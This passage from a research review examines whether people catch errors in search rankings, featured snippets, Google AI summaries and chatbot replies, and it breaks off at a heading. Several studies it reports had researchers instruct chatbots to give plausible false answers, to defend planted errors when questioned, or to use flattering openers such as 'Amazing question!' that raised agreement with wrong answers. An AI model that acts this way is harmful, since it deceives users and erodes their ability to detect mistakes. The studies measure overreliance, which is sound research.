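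In the two biased groups, support for the candidate whom the ranking favoured rose from 50% to 69%. The paper reports this as a 37.1% increase in that candidate's votes. Three smaller experiments in San Diego produced increases of 37 to 63%. Epstein's group later found 44.1% with a plain list in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, and reported shifts on subjects other than elections in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*

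The effect was much smaller when people knew the candidates. During India's 2014 election, a biased ranking increased the favoured candidate's votes by 10.6% among 2,150 undecided voters, yet the paper's abstract gives the general effect as 20% or more. The Indian figure reaches 19.8% only after the researchers exclude 56 people who moved against the ranking, and excluding those who resisted would make any form of persuasion look stronger.

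These experiments show that people can form a one-sided view even when the opposing case is available to them. In San Diego, participants spent most of their time on the first of the five pages of results. The experiments can't give the rate at which people detect errors, because a vote isn't an error.

Few people noticed the bias, and noticing didn't protect them. In the large US experiment, 8.6% of people in the biased groups wrote a comment that showed awareness of it, and votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45% among them, compared with 36% among the others. That gap might be due to chance, but a later experiment by the same group found a larger one, 68% against 37%. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. The way the researchers measured awareness may also matter.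 They counted people as aware only if they volunteered words such as "biased", and someone who had seen page after page against one candidate might well write that and still believe the pages.

### Searching to check a false story

People also use ranked lists to check what they have read elsewhere, and media-literacy campaigns encourage this. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants rated popular news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. A rating counted as correct if it matched the most common verdict from a panel of professional fact-checkers.

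In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched before rating an article and another didn't. In the other three, the same people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of ratings that called an article true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
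| 2. New articles, same people twice | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3. The same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5. New articles, search required and recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the first, people rated false articles true about 30% of the time without searching and about 36% of the time when they searched. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to false.

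Aslett and colleagues explain this with *data voids*, subjects or phrases for which a search engine has little credible material to return. Unreliable publishers reuse each other's stories, while reputable outlets may ignore the subject or describe it in different words. Fact-checks often take days or weeks, and most false stories are never checked. Someone who looks up a false story may therefore find several pages that repeat it and take them as confirmation.

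One article in the fifth experiment claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included this phrase returned at least one unreliable source 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without the word "engineered" never did.

In that experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that participants saw. Searchers were more likely than people who hadn't searched to believe a false article when at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable news sites. Searchers who saw only highly reliable sources were neither more nor less likely to believe it than non-searchers. These comparisons don't prove that the unreliable results caused the belief, because people got different results partly by typing different queries, and they may have differed in other ways.

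About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. The gap was still large after the researchers excluded the original article from the results. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way, which left them more exposed to the stories they were trying to check. There was weaker evidence that people whose politics matched an article's slant also saw more unreliable results.

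Searching also helped by making people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality sources, where belief rose by 8 to 23 points. Without searching, some of these people would have rejected a true story because they distrusted its publisher. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true and false articles rose together, so people seem to have become less suspicious. In the second and fourth, belief in false articles rose more, so searching probably made people worse at telling the two apart.

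The fact-checkers often disagreed. When the researchers kept only the false articles whose verdict would stand even if one checker changed their mind, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they analysed. Searching can also make people more sceptical of misleading content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start and may have easily found reliable pages about them, whereas Aslett's COVID-19 articles were at most three days old.

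### Disagreement that people can see

None of these experiments varied the number of links, but people made mistakes even when shown ten or thirty. More links help only if they add something different. The quality of the sources matters even more. Pogacar and colleagues randomly assigned the mix of pages, and accuracy ranged from 23% to 65% depending on that mix alone.

The students' mostly wrong lists did include two right pages, but these were easy to miss. For eight of the ten treatments, the extract was just the page's first two sentences, which might not include its verdict. The students made an average of 3.5 clicks per question, and someone who opened three of the ten pages at random would miss both right ones almost half the time.

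In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested whether making a ranking's bias easier to see reduces its effect on votes. They gave 3,600 people search results about the two main candidates in the 2015 British election. With a biased ranking and no warning, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A banner warning that the ranking favoured that candidate reduced the increase to 22.1%. When labels beside each result also showed which candidate it supported, the increase fell to 13.8%, and people clicked more on the sixteenth result, where the labels switched to the other candidate. Unlike a general warning, the labels showed people where to find the opposing case.

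The researchers found no such effect when they alternated results for the two candidates, and they suggest that election searches might need an equal-time rule. The alternating list favoured neither candidate, so the result follows partly from the design. An equal-time rule also suits elections better than questions of fact. If eight of the ten pages about melatonin are right, giving each side five places would show the traveller five wrong pages instead of two.

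## What happens when one answer sits above the list?

People give extra weight to whatever comes first on a page of results, and a featured snippet or an AI summary puts a single answer there. Readers could still use the list below to check that answer for mistakes. Researchers have often recorded whether people look past the answer, but less often whether they notice when it is wrong.

### A wrong snippet above a balanced list

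Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, gave 96 people in Britain four medical questions about whether a treatment helps: melatonin for jet lag, dental sealants for tooth decay, traction for low back pain and antioxidants for women with fertility problems. Cochrane reviews support melatonin and sealants but not traction or antioxidants. In a small pilot study, most people had been unsure about all four.

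For each question, participants gave an answer, looked at a page of ten results, rated the credibility of each one and answered again. One version of the page was a plain list. The other three had a featured snippet at the top, which gave the correct answer, the incorrect answer, or the answer that contradicted the participant's first one. On every page, half the results were right and half were wrong. Participants could read the titles, addresses and extracts but couldn't open the pages.

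| Page | Right at first, of 96 | Right afterwards | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 67 | 63 | 14 | 10 |
| Correct snippet | 58 | 72 | 10 | 24 |
| Incorrect snippet | 60 | 31 | 33 | 4 |
| Snippet contradicting the first answer | 58 | 52 | 29 | 23 |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's test statistics, which count each answer ten times, apparently because the data had a row for every result on the page. With each person counted once, the drop after an incorrect snippet is still far too large to be chance, and the gain after a correct one is unlikely to be chance. The small declines with the plain list and the contradicting snippet could easily be chance.

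Only 31 of the 96 people answered correctly after seeing an incorrect snippet, a detection rate of 32%. Of the 60 people whose first answer was correct, 33 abandoned it, which is overreliance even under the strict definition. With the plain list, 14 of 67 people abandoned a correct answer.

People also had trouble judging when to believe a snippet that contradicted them. Of the 58 people who had a right answer and saw a wrong snippet, 29 (50%) switched to the snippet's answer, compared with 23 of the 38 (61%) who had a wrong answer and saw a right snippet. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

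Sensitivity was also low. Participants rejected 32% of the incorrect snippets and 25% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.2. Their first answers would have conflicted with 63% of the incorrect snippets and 40% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the page improved anyone's judgement. The snippet mainly made people more willing to accept its answer, much as Pogacar's students became more willing to accept the majority view on a page.

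Participants gave snippets an average credibility rating of 7.8 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.5 for the top result of a plain list. They rated incorrect snippets higher than correct ones, 8.5 against 6.8. The experiment used only one correct and one incorrect passage for each question, so a few persuasive passages could produce the difference between incorrect and correct snippets, and it doesn't mean that falsehoods are generally more believable.

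Average confidence rose about as much after an incorrect snippet (from 3.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale) as after a correct one (from 3.5 to 4.9), so people could not rely on their own doubts to warn them of an error. People who had been unsure at the start were the most vulnerable, with 80% giving the wrong answer after an incorrect snippet, compared with 44% of those who had been confident.

Snippets can still be worth having if they are usually right. In this experiment, people were right 75% of the time with a correct snippet, 32% with an incorrect one and 66% with a plain list. If those figures held generally, snippets would have to be right about 78% of the time to match the list. The threshold drops to about 58% if we measure how much accuracy changed from people's first answers, which happened to be more accurate before they saw the plain list. Real lists are often more than half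 right, which would raise the threshold.

### Attention to the box

An eye-tracking experiment suggests one reason why the rest of the page gives so little protection. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to answer 20 questions each. Six people saw ten ordinary results, twelve saw a single passage above the results, and twelve saw several passages. The single passage was useful for half of the questions, but for the rest it was on the right subject without answering the question. When the question was how the US health programmes Medicare and Medicaid differ, for example, the useless passage warned about telephone scams.

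| Average per question | Ten results only | Useful passage above | Useless passage above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 104 seconds | 86 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Time on opened pages | 85 seconds | 55 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Results opened | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Searches with no click | 2% | 14% | 5% |

People spent about half of their viewing time on the results page looking at a useful passage, compared with about 31% for the first result in a plain list. They noticed when the passage was useless, looking at it for 6.5 seconds instead of 9.5 and moving on to the list sooner. But they still opened fewer pages than people who had no passage, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of too much trust.

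The plain-list group had only six people, though, so the gap could reflect who happened to be in that group. A useless passage is also much easier to recognize than a wrong one.

People may not open the pages even when they can. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), the links worked, but only 18% of the 182 participants clicked on anything. More than half of the clicks went to the page the snippet came from.

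This experiment used questions with no settled answer, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and included only people without strong views. The top four results for each topic were always the same pages, two in favour and two against, and the researchers varied which one appeared as the snippet. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a snippet in favour moved 0.55 points towards agreement, while those who saw one against moved 0.28 points towards disagreement.

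Many participants seem to have thought carefully about what they read. They described arguments that were new to them, and one doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. On average, their views still moved toward the one in the snippet. The experiment had no plain list for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of being first.

### Summaries that leave out half of the page

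Because an AI summary draws on several pages, it can present only one side of an issue even when the list of results contains both. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with 2,004 American adults.

Participants saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results on its topic: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. For most participants, the page also had a 100-word summary written by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary was also in the results.

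Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read a summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale, and those who read a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Both shifts are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The corresponding changes after summaries of benefits could be due to chance.

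The researchers put the summary either at the top of the page or in the middle. Attitudes moved by roughly half a point when it was at the top and by 0.3 points when it was in the middle. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Because the summary still influenced attitudes with several search results above it, being first doesn't explain all of its effect.

Someone who read the whole page could have seen that the summary left out half of the evidence, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone noticed. Participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, which makes it less likely that they read more. As in the 2022 snippet experiment, they couldn't open the results.

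### Claims that go beyond their sources

The summaries in that experiment were one-sided by design. To find out how faithful real ones are, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026 (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. All 12 queries that began with "does" produced one, so the traveller who asks "Does melatonin help prevent jet lag?" would probably see one too.

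The overall figure is low partly because roughly half the trending searches were about sports, and many were just a name or a few words. The researchers suggest that people who type full questions may be less familiar with the subject. If so, the people most likely to see a summary would also be among the least able to spot its mistakes.

The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the pages its summary cited. People who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98.

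| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported by a cited page | 89.0% |
| Missing from all the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

By this count, 11.0% of claims were unsupported. Because summaries contained 13 claims on average, only 42% of summaries had support for every claim. There was about one contradicted claim for every three summaries.

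An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, one summary said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available from the seller AXS, which none of its cited pages mentioned. In other cases, the evidence may have been on social media or video sites, which the researchers didn't collect. If those sites supported every unsupported claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. A weather forecast could also be correct when Google displayed it but no longer match the cited page a few hours later.

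Contradictions are stronger evidence of a mistake. One summary said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, while a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. But a supported claim can also be false if the cited page is wrong, so this kind of audit measures how faithfully a summary follows its sources, not its accuracy.

Health summaries did best, with support for 94.8% of their claims. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of 3,474 medical summaries, estimated that only 57% of the statements the researchers could compare with a cited page had support, with a margin of error of about 11 points. About a fifth of all statements in those summaries were factual claims with no citation.

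The two audits' results probably differ so much because the audits used different tests for whether a citation supported a claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the summary backed it up. The medical audit checked only the citation attached to each statement. The searches and the automated checkers differed too. The medical audit is closer to what happens when a reader opens the link beside one sentence, and it suggests that the reader often wouldn't find support there. If most of the unsupported statements are still true, missing support is only a weak sign that a statement is wrong.

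### When the summary and the snippet disagree

Google sometimes puts an AI summary and a featured snippet on the same page, which gives readers two prominent answers to compare. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found both on 322 of 1,508 results pages about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. The two answers were inconsistent about a third of the time. The parts that Google highlighted, which are all a hurried reader might see, were inconsistent 41% of the time.

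Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of the pairs. Another 18.7% gave different numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and 11.8% disagreed about matters such as how serious a risk is or under what conditions advice applies. Some of these differences may be harmless, but a parent who reads only one answer won't know that the other gives a different age or a stricter condition.

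Both formats also usually left out advice to consult a health professional, which appeared in only 11% of the summaries and 7% of the snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice, so omitting it was an error only where a parent needed it.

Google seems to catch some poor summaries itself. The researchers found 157 summaries that were in a page's code but hidden from users. When one of these shared a page with a snippet, the two were consistent only 31% of the time, compared with 67% for visible summaries. This screening spares users some errors but also hides some of the clearest disagreements from them.

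### How often people open the sources

People rarely use the links that would let them check a summary. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened after 91,121 visits to Google results pages.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
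|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries only for particular kinds of search. Someone who asks a short factual question may not need to click on anything. The gaps remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for differences between users, but other differences between the searches could still matter. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page. They counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary.

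A field experiment in early 2026 removed most of these doubts by assigning the summaries at random. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as normal. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

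Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the summary made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. People clicked on no outside website in 72% of searches when the summary was visible and 54% when it was hidden. On searches for which Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

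When the summary was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time, hiding it raised the average number of clicks from 0.32 to 0.60. When the summary was lower down, hiding it made no difference. The extension didn't set the summary's position, so searches with a lower summary may have differed in other ways.

The remaining participants had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked on even fewer outside sites, but many dropped out or found ways around the extension, so their results are harder to interpret.

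### Google's reply

In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, an opinion article arguing for stronger regulation of AI summaries, Radsch (2026) reports that Google disputed Pew's method. In 2025 the company's head of Search said that total clicks were stable and that their quality had risen. Radsch objects that Google published no evidence for this.

The field experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Agarwal and Sen's revised results put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. In an article about those results, they report that people who reached a website stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had AI summaries. The experiment also found no increase in searches over two weeks to make up for the lost clicks, but it can't rule out a slower change in habits.

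People who had the summaries didn't report a better search experience than people who didn't, or say that information was easier to find. This is surprising if summaries save as much effort as the fall in clicks suggests. People may not notice small savings of effort, and those whose summaries were hidden didn't know what the summaries would have told them.

### Why fewer clicks need not mean fewer errors caught

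Clicks on a plain list are a poor measure of checking, because people often have to open a page to get an answer. A traveller who clicks on a hospital's page about melatonin may be looking for a first answer, with nothing yet to check. When a summary supplies that answer, the click disappears, but no checking is lost. The experiment can't show how many of the missing clicks would have come from people looking for a first answer.

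People can also catch an error without clicking. They may already know that the summary is wrong, see a conflicting extract below it or run another search. Opening a page doesn't guarantee that they will notice the error, as the searches for false news stories showed.

If AI summaries are more accurate than the pages people would otherwise have opened, users could check less and still end up with more correct answers. Neither the Pew data nor the field experiment recorded whether the summaries were accurate or what people believed after reading them.

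The click figures set a rough limit on how many errors people catch by opening cited sources. Suppose that one summary in ten contains a serious mistake. People opened a cited source on about 1% of visits, so even if they did so only when the summary was wrong, and always found the mistake, they would catch a tenth of the errors this way. The true share is probably much smaller, since people don't know in advance which summaries are wrong. They might catch more errors in other ways, but in the 2022 experiment, where an incorrect snippet sat above ten results, five of them correct, two thirds of people ended up with the wrong answer after reading only the extracts.

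## Do people catch fewer errors in a chat reply than in search results?

A chat reply omits the list of search results that still appears below a featured snippet or an AI summary. But a chatbot can answer a question that no single page answers, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

Chat replies and search results are hard to compare fairly because they contain different kinds of errors. A chatbot may give a figure that appears on no website, while a list of results may include a page with false information that a chatbot would have left out. If people make more mistakes with a chatbot, they may be worse at noticing errors in its replies, or they may have seen more errors. Most experiments can't separate these explanations.

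### Choosing between two cars

In spring 2023, for *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine they ran a city delivery service and needed to buy SUVs. Each participant compared five pairs of vehicles and chose the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Cargo space meant the space behind the driver's seat with all the other seats folded down, so every pair had a right answer that people could work out from four measurements.

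The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The tool answered in sentences and showed its calculations, but it gave no sources. It also couldn't refer back to earlier questions, so using it was closer to getting a series of single answers than to having a conversation. Everyone could make up to ten queries per pair.

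GPT-3.5 was usually right about the popular models in the first four pairs. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. An error like this is hard to spot because the figure is real but measures the wrong thing. The traveller from the melatonin example would face a similar error if a chat reply gave a dose meant for insomnia instead of jet lag.

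| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right on the four easy pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right on the hard pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference on the easy pairs could be due to chance, but the difference on the hard pair is much too large for that.

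Of the 51 people who used the GPT-3.5 tool, 24 got a right reply about the hard pair, and all 24 chose correctly. The other 27 were left with a wrong reply, and all 27 chose wrongly. They had no false alarms, and their error detection rate was zero, although with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 13%. Because everyone followed the reply, there is no sign that they could tell a right one from a wrong one.

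Whether people got a wrong reply depended largely on how they asked. Of the 30 people who made only one query, 23 got a wrong reply. Most of those 23 had pasted the whole question into the box, while the seven who got a right reply had tended to put it in their own words. All 11 people who made four or more queries got right replies, so they had no error to catch. Nobody who got a wrong reply asked about the same car or measurement again.

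Afterwards, both groups gave their tool nearly the same high rating for reliability. More than half of the people with the GPT-3.5 tool had just based a decision on a wrong figure, so they probably hadn't noticed the error.

The 93% for the search engine is the share of people who chose correctly, which the published estimates imply was 27 of 29, not the share who caught an error. The paper doesn't report how many of them ever saw a wrong figure for the 4Runner. The search engine often led people to pages that compared vehicles side by side. Search protected people from this mistake, but it may have done so by showing them the right figure at once rather than by helping them reject a wrong one.

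GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and the researchers chose the hard pair because the model got it wrong, so the 47% doesn't show how often today's chatbots mislead people. Participants had no citations to check and earned no bonus for accuracy. A single question can also be unusual, as with the one bad route in the flight-planning experiment. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues found that highlighting doubtful figures led more people to ask again, so people won't necessarily accept errors this often.

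### An explanation or the passages behind it

A fairer comparison would have people judge the same claims with different help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asking 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Some read ChatGPT's judgment of the claim and its reasons, while others read passages that a retrieval system had found in Wikipedia.

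People who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall. But when the explanation was wrong, they relied on it too much and their accuracy fell. The participants didn't write their own queries, so differences in how they asked can't explain this result, though they did explain some of the difference between the car buyers.

The explanation and the passages differ in much the same way as the command and status displays in the icing experiment. An explanation gives a verdict and reasons that support it, while a passage describes the subject and leaves the reader to decide whether it fits the claim. Deciding takes longer, but it gives the reader a chance to notice when the passage doesn't fit.

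Si and colleagues also tried a two-sided explanation, in which the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people did no better than with the passages. People also did no better with the explanation and the passages together than with the passages alone, possibly because they read the explanation first and then looked in the passages for support. But with 80 people spread over several conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

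The combined condition most resembles a modern chat reply, which usually links to its sources. If the result holds for current systems, adding sources to an explanation won't necessarily make people as careful as they would be with the sources alone.

People may find a reply more believable because it is conversational. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible when it was presented as a conversation than as static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a paper on designing AI assistants for search, draws a similar conclusion from *Blending Queries and Conversations*, the study of 22 people who used both web search and chat. Their trust in chat was often misplaced, and they trusted it because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

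Some of those participants thought chat was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Wrong answers can also sound reasonable, so even a suspicious reader can't easily spot them by how they sound.

### A search engine one click away

Most people who use a chatbot can also use a search engine, so Yazan and colleagues gave their 199 participants both. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, searched the web and gave working links, but half of its answers were wrong. A button beside the answers opened Google's results without an AI summary. Participants could also question the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

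The main results are regression coefficients, which can be converted into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Participants' odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Their odds of agreeing with the chatbot were only about three times as high when it was right.

By a rough calculation from the coefficients, participants agreed with about two thirds of the chatbot's right answers and a little under half of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, meaning they had limited ability to tell the two apart. When the chatbot was wrong, they chose the right option only about three times in ten, so many who rejected its answer picked another wrong one.

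Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, and those who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look elsewhere. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, wrote that they "kind of blindly trust it."

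The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened, so even those who wanted to check an answer usually ran their own search instead of following its sources.

Opening more ordinary web pages had no clear relation to accuracy. The study's design partly explains this. The researchers picked each of the chatbot's wrong answers to match the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the chatbot said Asian elephants. The elephant study came five years later but became better known, and several websites call it the first. A participant who ran a search could easily have found support for the chatbot's mistake.

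Search would probably be more useful for catching an invented figure that no website repeats. Some of the answers the researchers counted as correct are also open to dispute. They accepted 2009, in France, as the year a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right and counted 2000, in Estonia, as wrong, although they acknowledge that Estonia created a legal basis for access in 2000. Someone who read about both cases and chose Estonia counted as overreliant if the chatbot had given the same answer.

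### Asking a second AI

People who consulted other AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, tended to answer more accurately. Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting such sources to guard against overreliance. But participants chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may already have been more careful or better at the task.

The researchers tested this possibility with two comparisons. People who used many AI sources were more accurate than people who used few. But when the researchers compared each person's answers with one another, people did no better on the questions for which they had consulted more AI sources than usual. If consulting another AI made an answer more accurate, the second comparison should have shown a benefit too.

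A second AI may still help, since people may consult more sources when a question is hard, which would hide a benefit. But on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, the link between AI sources and accuracy was weak enough that it could be chance. The link was clear only on the questions the chatbot got right. Consulting another AI seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it alerted them to wrong ones.

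Several other differences between people affected how much they doubted the chatbot more than how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. People who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The reverse was true of people who thought a question was too hard for it. People who felt familiar with the subject were less likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. The exception was knowledge of AI terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model". People who knew more of these terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right.

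The chatbot's manner may also have made people less suspicious. For roughly half of the participants, it used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with this warm version as with the neutral one. The researchers stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance. Warmth therefore probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

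The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better with search alone. A 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues did include such a group. As Yazan and colleagues summarize it, people answering medical questions checked less and were less accurate when they had AI answers than when they had none. Web search made them less likely to agree blindly with the AI, but it didn't eliminate the difference.

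### When a helpful assistant starts giving false answers

Participants who see wrong answers from the start may learn to be wary. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, gave people time to build trust first. In their study, 917 people in the United States and Britain answered questions in three rounds, each on a different topic: the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three questions and three videos that contained the answers.

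One group had only the videos. The others also had a chat assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could process the videos. For one of these groups, the researchers told the assistant to give plausible but wrong answers in the third round, and it did so more than 90% of the time.

In that round, people who had missed the part of the video with the answer were right only about 20% of the time. People who had missed it but had no assistant were right about half the time, so a false reply was considerably worse than no reply. Among those who had watched that part, false replies lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points.

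Participants chose whether to watch, so those figures may overstate how well watching protects people. Those who watched may have been more careful in other ways, or may have watched because they already doubted the assistant. The researchers assigned people to the false assistant at random, so its overall effect doesn't have this problem. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people with the longer videos got a little over 40% of the answers right with the false assistant, compared with roughly three quarters when they had only the videos.

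As with the wrong featured snippets, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or one that gave false information.

Some participants did become suspicious. With the short videos, people went from the assistant to the relevant part of the video for 15.7% of questions when the assistant was false and 7.9% when it was helpful. With the longer videos, the difference was smaller, at 13.8% and 9.9%. People with the false assistant and short videos also took slightly longer than those with no assistant, while the helpful assistant saved time.

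The two helpful rounds probably contributed to the result. Participants watched less and asked the assistant more as the experiment went on, and Møller and colleagues attribute the result to earlier good experience combined with later false answers. The pilots who received automatic route suggestions had also seen two good ones before the bad one.

This experiment compares chat with videos, not with a ranked list. Text is easier to check than video because people can skim it or search for a word. However, the experiment is one of the few with a recent model, and people still accepted false answers when the evidence was a few clicks away.

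### Questioning the source of the error

People can challenge a chatbot's answer, which they can't do with a web page. This ought to help them find mistakes, but whether it does depends on how the chatbot responds.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a GPT-4 chatbot's replies and recorded what 77 participants did. The participants ranked items for survival on the Moon and in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They worked online on their own computers, with a search page available and 15 minutes for each task. The chatbot could insert 11 errors into the summary and 20 into the travel advice. In one, it wrote that sneezing flushes out cells rather than particles.

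The chatbot defended its errors when participants questioned them, as the researchers had instructed. One participant said they asked for the results and explained why they disagreed, but then "it convinced me." Others asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and still relied on the chatbot.

The researchers found this sequence of hesitating, asking again and giving in among nine participants in the survival task, all in a group with high overreliance. These people noticed that something might be wrong, but they asked the source of the error again. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, too, people with high trust in chatbots preferred questioning the same chatbot to looking elsewhere.

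Whether that is a mistake depends on the model. The chatbot in that experiment could search the web again and change its answer, and people did slightly better on questions for which they sent it more messages than usual. Follow-up questions are worthwhile if a chatbot admits its mistakes, but users can't easily tell such a chatbot from one that convincingly defends a false answer.

Liu and colleagues used software to group similar sequences of clicks, scrolling and typing, then checked how these patterns related to the number of errors people kept. Participants with low overreliance spent time reading the task before asking the chatbot anything. In the travel task, they also pasted text less often and sometimes edited it afterwards, while those with high overreliance pasted long passages five or six times a minute.

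Some of these links follow almost automatically from how the study measured overreliance. In the summary and travel tasks, it was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text, so anyone who pasted whole paragraphs without editing would score highly. Early reading is more interesting because it doesn't copy or remove any errors by itself. It may give people an expectation to compare with the reply. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to read first, so it may also just be what careful people do. The study had no search-only group, so we can't tell from these patterns whether a list of results would have led people to catch more errors.

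### How equal accuracy can hide missed errors

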